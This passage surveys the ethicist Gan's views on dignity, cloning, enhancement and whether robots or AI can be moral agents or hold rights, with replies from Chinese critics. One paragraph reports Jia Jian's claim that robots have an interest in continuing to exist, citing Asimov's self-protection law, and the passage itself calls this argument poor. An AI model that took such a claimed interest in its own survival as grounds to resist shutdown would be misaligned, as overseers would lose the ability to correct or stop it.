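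Dignity was not always so central for him. In *Human dignity as a right*, Gan (2009) defined it as a moral right to be free from insult. He counted it as one human right among others, not as their foundation, and saw obvious defects in theories that explain dignity by autonomy or by the person being an end in himself. In the reply to Ricken he accepts the end-in-himself theory, and in 2025 he calls autonomy the substance of dignity, which is close to the autonomy theory. He doesn't explain either change.

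The narrow definition may owe something to the German debates Gan had followed in Munich in 2007. Germany's constitution declares human dignity inviolable but doesn't define it. As Gan reported that year, both sides in the disputes over embryo research and euthanasia therefore appealed to it. Norbert Hoerster proposed dropping the word from ethics because he thought it had no descriptive content. Most others preferred to fight over its meaning rather than leave such a powerful constitutional term to their opponents. By Gan's count, which he calls incomplete, 25 German books on dignity appeared between 2003 and 2007.

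One of the cases behind this debate was a kidnapping in Frankfurt on 27 September 2002, when a law student abducted and killed an eleven-year-old child. The city's deputy police chief ordered officers to threaten the suspect, who then revealed that the child was dead and where he had hidden the body. The kidnapper received a life sentence in July 2003. In December 2004 a Frankfurt court convicted the deputy chief because the threat had violated the suspect's dignity, which nothing could justify. His defenders replied that he had been forced to weigh a criminal's dignity against a child's life, and that citizens would lose faith in a state that favoured the criminal.

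In 2007 Gan sympathized with the police. He wrote that the German devotion to principle was harsh and indifferent to legitimate human feelings. This is hard to reconcile with his other work. Two years earlier he had defended the ban on coercing suspects even when coercion would speed up an investigation, and in 2022 he treated the ban as absolute. He might distinguish a threat from torture, but he justifies the ban by saying that coercion breaks a person's will, which is also the purpose of a threat.

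Gan's view of the air security law is easier to infer from his principles. From early 2005 the law allowed the German armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner before the hijackers could use it as a weapon. Its supporters argued that the passengers would die in any case. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in February 2006 because it violated the passengers' right to life and turned them into a means of saving others. Gan reports the ruling without taking sides, but the passengers are in much the same position as the climber at the end of the rope, so he would have to agree with the court.

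His 2009 definition fits neither case. A government that shoots down an airliner doesn't insult the passengers, and the wrong in threatening a suspect is mainly coercion. To explain these rulings, he needs the idea of the person as an end in himself, which may be one reason he came back to it.

### Cloning

Gan first applied his view of rights to the design of human beings in a 2003 paper published in *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学). At the end of 2002, there had been claims that the first cloned baby was about to be born. Gan argued that cloning a person is never permissible. He accepted therapeutic cloning, in which researchers take stem cells from a cloned embryo, because he put a patient's life before the embryo's.

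His first objection to human cloning is that it is unsafe. Scientists could learn to clone people safely only by trying, and failed attempts would lead to miscarriages and disabled children. He then argues that cloning would be wrong even if it were safe, and considers four purposes for which people might want it.

- **Children for infertile couples.** The child would largely copy one parent's genes and lose the openness of a new genome. Twins share their genes, but the combination is new when they receive it.
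- **Replacing someone who has died.** The family would always compare the child with the person they had lost, and his life would serve their memories. Gan admits that many parents have selfish motives, such as support in old age, but their children at least have a face of their own.
- **Children for single people.** The child would never have two parents, which Gan thinks harms children. He concedes that this applies equally to artificial insemination for single women.
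- **Improving humanity.** The designers would fix another person's traits according to their own values. The child could not undo their choice, and would find it hard to see himself as the author of his life or as the equal of those who made him.

The last argument, which draws on Habermas, is the strongest. The second blames cloning for the behaviour of relatives, who could choose to treat the child as a person in his own right. Gan also overlooks the non-identity problem. He compares the clone with a naturally conceived child who has a new genome, but that would be a different child. Without cloning, the clone would not exist. Gan could reply that someone who is glad to be alive can still have had his rights violated. He would then have to show that a copied genome violates a right and is not just a disadvantage.

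### Changing oneself and designing one's children

In his 2025 paper on naturalness and autonomy, Gan sides broadly with bioliberals, who want people to decide for themselves about their bodies, against bioconservatives, who treat nature as a moral standard. He argues that nature is indifferent to us and that we cannot derive duties from it. He concludes that people may change their surroundings and their own genes, as long as they harm no one else and keep their ability to choose. They may sell their labour but not themselves. If a change affects nature or the human species on a large scale, he wants society to agree to it and any damage to remain controllable and reversible.

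Gan also treats justice as a limit on enhancement, but he applies it loosely. He admits that enhanced people would have an advantage over the rest. But to give everyone the same start, the state would have to equip every newborn with the same body, intelligence and diligence, and he ranks liberty above that kind of equality. He would object to enhancement that seriously damages equal opportunity, but he does not say how much damage is serious.

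Gan is more cautious about claims on public money. The British philosopher John Harris argues that prolonging a life is a way of saving it, since both postpone death. Gan presents the reply that rescuing people from danger is a stricter duty than extending a life that is already complete. He concludes that the state has no binding duty to extend lives beyond the natural span, which he puts at about 80 years for now.

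Gan is strictest about designing children. He finds no moral justification for doing so for non-therapeutic reasons, whereas Harris would let parents choose a child's sex, hair colour and intelligence. Gan argues that parents can't know whether the child will later approve, and that a child can rebel against his education but not against his genes. He thinks even designing children to be good would be wrong, since it would take away their freedom to choose between good and evil. He would let adults decide for themselves whether to improve their own moral character by medical means.

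The two papers are largely consistent. Gan already wrote in 2003 that human nature has no special moral status and that people may alter their own bodies and minds. In both papers he objects when one person makes an irreversible choice for another. In 2003 he condemned cloning and the genetic design of new people outright, whereas in 2025 he rejects a blanket ban on enhancing future people. He asks instead whether a change would violate their rights or limit their future, and whether they would later approve of it. But if parents can never be sure of that approval, hardly any non-therapeutic change could pass this test. The 2025 paper doesn't discuss cloning, but cloning would presumably fail too.

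The larger shift is in his attitude to nature. In 2003 he wrote that a person's natural endowment has a dignity which outsiders may not violate. In 2025 he criticized a similar idea, Habermas's species ethics, which holds that people need a shared biological origin, beyond anyone's control, to see one another as equals. Gan objected that a species can't perceive or reflect, so an ethics of the species has no subject. He kept Habermas's argument about self-determination, that designed children would feel that others had determined their lives.

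But he still relies partly on nature as a standard. He needs a line between illness and health to allow therapy for children while forbidding other changes. At the end of the 2025 paper, he defines health as the natural completeness of the body, because people would otherwise treat every imperfection as a disease.

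## How he came to write about robots and AI

Gan's work on who can have rights led him from infants and animals to machines. In 2017 *Studies in Ethics* (伦理学研究), the journal of the Chinese Ethics Society, published his article *机器人怎么可能拥有权利* ("How Could Robots Possibly Have Rights?"). As the title suggests, he thinks robots cannot have rights. It is his only article that clearly deals with machines, though there may be others.

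The outline of his argument comes from a critic, Yang Tongjin, a philosopher at Guangxi University who works on environmental ethics. Yang had already disagreed with Gan at the 2004 forum on applied ethics. His 2020 paper *道德关怀范围的持续扩展* ("The Continuing Expansion of the Scope of Moral Concern") cites Gan's article and sums up his view in one sentence, which also covers a 2019 article by Lei Ruipeng and Feng Junyan on whether robots are moral agents. The sentence is a fair guide to Gan's position but doesn't include every step of his reasoning.

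A second article by Gan may also deal with AI. "Moral Object and Moral Subject: Seen from the Perspective of Applied Ethics" appears in the contents list of *Studies in Ethics* for 10 May 2025. The list gives no abstract, and the title would suit an essay on animals or future generations just as well. The same issue has articles by other writers on the value alignment of large AI models and the "ethical evolution" of algorithms.

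### Why 2017

Gan is not known to have said why he took up robots, so any explanation is an inference from dates and from his other work. The dates count against the most obvious explanation, government policy. Hou (2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* ("The Current State of AI Ethics Research in China"), traces the boom in Chinese AI ethics to a national plan for developing AI from July 2017, which uses the word "ethics" about fifteen times. Gan's article would have appeared about two months before the plan if *Studies in Ethics* published its third issue in May that year, as it did in 2025.

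A European debate more likely prompted Gan to take up the subject. Feng Jie (2019), a legal theorist in Tianjin, describes it in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("A Jurisprudential Reflection on the Legal Status of AI Agents"). A committee of the European Parliament drafted proposals on civil law for robots in May 2016, and in February 2017 the Parliament recommended a form of "electronic personhood" for autonomous robots. Gan read so much in German that he had probably heard of this. The subject had also come up closer to home, in *Philosophical Trends*, his own institute's journal, which in 2016 published an article by Du Yanyong on AI safety. The article proposed limits on how intelligent AI products may become and what people may use them for.

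Robots also raised a question that Gan had pursued for a decade. In his 2006 paper on the boundary of human rights, he asked which beings belong to the moral community. His papers on cloning and enhancement dealt with what technology may do to free individuals, and a machine that behaves like a person raises both issues.

### Following rules without understanding them

The debate relies on a distinction between moral subjects and moral objects. A moral subject, or moral agent, can act rightly or wrongly and answer for it. Following the American philosopher Paul Taylor, Yang holds that an agent must be able to tell right from wrong, weigh moral reasons, decide on the basis of them, find the will to carry out the decision, and answer to others for failing to. A moral object, or moral patient, is a being that others owe consideration because their actions can benefit or harm it. A healthy adult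 is both, while an infant is only a moral object.

Yang uses "moral subject" (道德主体) for both moral agents and moral patients, while most of the other Chinese papers on AI use it only for agents. Yang once translated "moral patient" as "moral customer", reasoning that human beings provide moral services to the rest of nature.

According to Yang's summary, Gan gives two reasons why a robot that keeps moral rules is still not a moral agent. It does not understand what the rules mean, and it runs pre-programmed software instead of acting on a principle. Both reasons match his later work. In his 2022 derivation of morality, Gan says that free individuals set their own duties and knowingly fulfil them, and a programmed robot does neither. His objection to designing virtuous children supports the same conclusion, since a machine built to be good has never had a choice between good and evil.

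Feng Jie makes a similar argument using a chimpanzee. If a keeper hits it for stealing another animal's banana, it learns that stealing leads to a blow, but not that stealing is wrong. Feng Jie thinks robots are in the same position, because their algorithms link one act to permission and another to punishment without any idea of "ought". A court's computer might find earlier cases with the same facts, but it could not understand why judges should decide similar cases the same way.

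These arguments only show that robots are not moral agents, whereas Gan's title denies them rights. Infants don't understand moral rules either, yet they have rights in Gan's own theory. He therefore needs a separate reason why a robot is not a moral object. His general account of rights supplies one, because it holds that a right protects an important interest, and a machine with no interests has nothing to protect. Yang doesn't report whether Gan used this argument in 2017.

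Jia Jian (2021), who teaches criminal law in Chongqing, claims that robots do have interests. In *被害者視角* ("The Victim's Perspective"), Jia lists three: continuing to exist, having some freedom to act and choose, and acquiring and keeping data. Jia supports the first with Isaac Asimov's fictional third law of robotics, which requires a robot to protect itself. This argument is poor because a manufacturer could give a robot that instruction simply to protect an expensive product. Jia's better argument is that future companion robots might feel pain and fear. If they did, Gan would have to either admit them to the moral community or exclude them, as he does animals.

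Gan's contract theory is more open to machines than his title suggests. In 2017 a robot plainly failed all three of Stemmer's conditions for joining the moral community, since it had no interests and could neither reason nor act. By 2026 AI agents can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. There is now a serious case that they reason and act, so excluding them depends entirely on the condition about interests. Gan could also exclude robots because they do not belong to the human family, but that rule already fits badly with his contract theory.

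### Yang's objections

Yang gives four replies to the argument about programmed rules. He says that in modern ethics, an act is judged mostly by its consequences rather than its motive. He points out that people judge companies and governments by their conduct, although organisations have no nervous system or feelings. He argues that nobody can observe another person's motives directly, so we infer them from behaviour and could do the same with a robot. He adds that human decisions also have prior causes, so they differ less from a machine's than people suppose.

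The point about consequences doesn't help much, because a lifebelt that saves a swimmer has good consequences, but nobody thinks it acted morally. Feng Jie has a convincing answer on companies. A company acts through people who understand its duties, and the law treats what they do on its behalf as the company's own act. A robot doesn't act through such people, because it acts on its own processing. The point about causes is a bigger problem for Gan, who makes freedom the source of morality. But even if every human decision has a cause, people still understand the rules they follow, so his other reason still holds.

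Machine behaviour is the hardest point for Gan, and it has become harder since he wrote. In 2017 it was fairly safe to describe a robot as following rules that a programmer had written. The large language models of 2026 learn most of their behaviour from huge amounts of text and from feedback, and nobody writes a rule for each case. They can explain a moral principle, apply it to a new case and give the arguments against it. They can also explain well why courts should decide like cases alike. Gan and Feng Jie would now have to say that a good explanation can come without understanding.

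That position is defensible, because a model trained on human moral writing would produce sensible moral sentences whether or not it understood them, so its words are weaker evidence of understanding than a person's. But the argument then depends on what understanding is, and pointing to the software no longer settles that. Gan has no known reply to Yang. If he wrote one, the 2025 article on moral objects and subjects is most likely to contain it, since Yang's whole case depends on that distinction.

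Yang's own reasons for treating robots as moral objects are less persuasive than his objections. He argues that people who abuse robots will get used to cruelty and go on to abuse other people. He also argues, drawing on Kant's remarks on faithful dogs, that such people damage their own humanity. He thinks that robots deserve something in return for their services, and that people who share their lives with robots form a moral community with them. His main example is sex robots. He wants users to obtain the robot's consent, because otherwise people would learn to treat consent as optional with one another.

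Most of these arguments concern the effects on human beings. Gan could accept a ban on abusing robots as an agreement among people, which is how he accepts rules on the treatment of animals. He would presumably also consider a sex robot's consent worthless, because the manufacturer decides when the robot gives it. Only the appeal to reciprocity might show that people owe something to the robot itself, and it works only if the robot can benefit from what it gets back.

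Yang goes further and counts advanced social robots as imperfect moral agents, alongside adolescents. They would have some rights, and adult humans would supervise and teach them. But he has future machines in mind, modeled on Sophia, the robot that received Saudi citizenship in 2017, and Ava from the film *Ex Machina*. He reserves full moral status for robots more advanced than Ava. He and Gan are therefore partly discussing different things, since a claim about programmed robots has little bearing on machines that don't exist yet.

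Others took positions between theirs. Hou reports that Dai Yibin, writing in *Studies in Ethics* in 2020, denied that robots could be moral agents because they have no mental states, but thought they might become moral objects once they had learned language and could actively engage with people, or once people had formed meaningful relationships with them. Both conditions sounded speculative in 2020. Chatbots now meet the language condition, and some users are deeply attached to them, so anyone who accepts Dai's test has to consider whether it already applies.

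### Who answers for the harm

Yang's summary doesn't cover responsibility, but Gan's premises imply a position on it. If a machine can't understand a duty, it can't be held responsible for breaking one, so the people who made, owned or used it must be. Feng Jie applies this reasoning to the law and finds three ways to compensate a victim. The owner, manufacturer or user can pay directly, set up a fund, or buy compulsory insurance as drivers do. Human beings pay in each case, so there is no need to make the robot a legal person. Punishing the robot would also be pointless, because punishment is supposed to make offenders see that they did wrong.

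Jia disagrees and would hold the robot itself liable if its designers and makers took proper care and it could perceive its situation and control its actions. Jia mentions a foreign proposal to switch off an offending robot for a week. But that penalty would affect the owner more than the robot, and the victim would still need someone with money to pay compensation.

Jia does identify a real problem. When an AI agent works alone for hours, a harmful act may not result from any careless decision by its designer or user. Gan's principle that only people can be responsible doesn't settle which people a court should hold responsible. Duan Weiwen, another philosopher in Hou's survey, at least distinguishes the responsibility of those who control a system from that of its designers. Insurance or a fund would also cover cases where nobody was careless.

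### The same conclusion on Marxist grounds

Recent Chinese papers tend to agree with Gan about agency, but for different reasons. *人工智能体能否成为道德主体?* ("Can an AI Agent Be a Moral Subject?"), a 2026 paper in a journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, bases its answer on Marx's philosophy of practice. It argues that people become moral subjects through material production, in which they transform the world and themselves and so learn to form intentions, choose between values and take responsibility. It describes AI as a tool that embodies human knowledge but stands outside the social relations of production, and so can't carry the moral feelings and responsibilities that history has formed in people.

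Gan would accept the Marxist paper's conclusion and its emphasis on freedom, but not its starting point. He begins with separate individuals who have interests and agree on rules, while the Marxist account begins with social labour. The two accounts would also differ on a machine with interests and free choice. Gan's theory would give it a claim to join the contract, whereas on the Marxist account its status would still depend on whether it had a place in social production. That test is awkward now that AI systems write software and deal with customers. A Marxist could answer that looms also took part in production, and that what matters is who directs the work.

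Other papers separate humans from AI on different grounds. Zhang Shuo and Dong Jun (2025), in *认知科学视域下人工智能道德主体地位辨析* ("AI's Moral Status in the Light of Cognitive Science"), deny that AI is a moral agent and treat language, thought and culture as capacities specific to humans as moral subjects. Language seems a weak boundary in 2026. Tian Haiping (2025), in *人与类人之间的道德前景* ("The Moral Prospects Between Humans and AI Agents"), relies on intentionality, the way a mind is directed at things, and argues that AI agents lack subjecthood and so ultimately remain tools. This argument is closer to Gan's point about understanding, and harder to refute by showing what a machine can do.

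The Marxist paper also offers a political argument that would strengthen Gan's case. It warns that if people treat AI as a moral subject, they will hand over their moral judgement and lose the habit of using it, and that blaming the machine will hide who really has power. A company has an obvious reason to welcome the idea of responsible machines if it can then say its system made the decision. Gan wants institutions that hold people to their duties, so he could adopt this warning without the rest of the theory.
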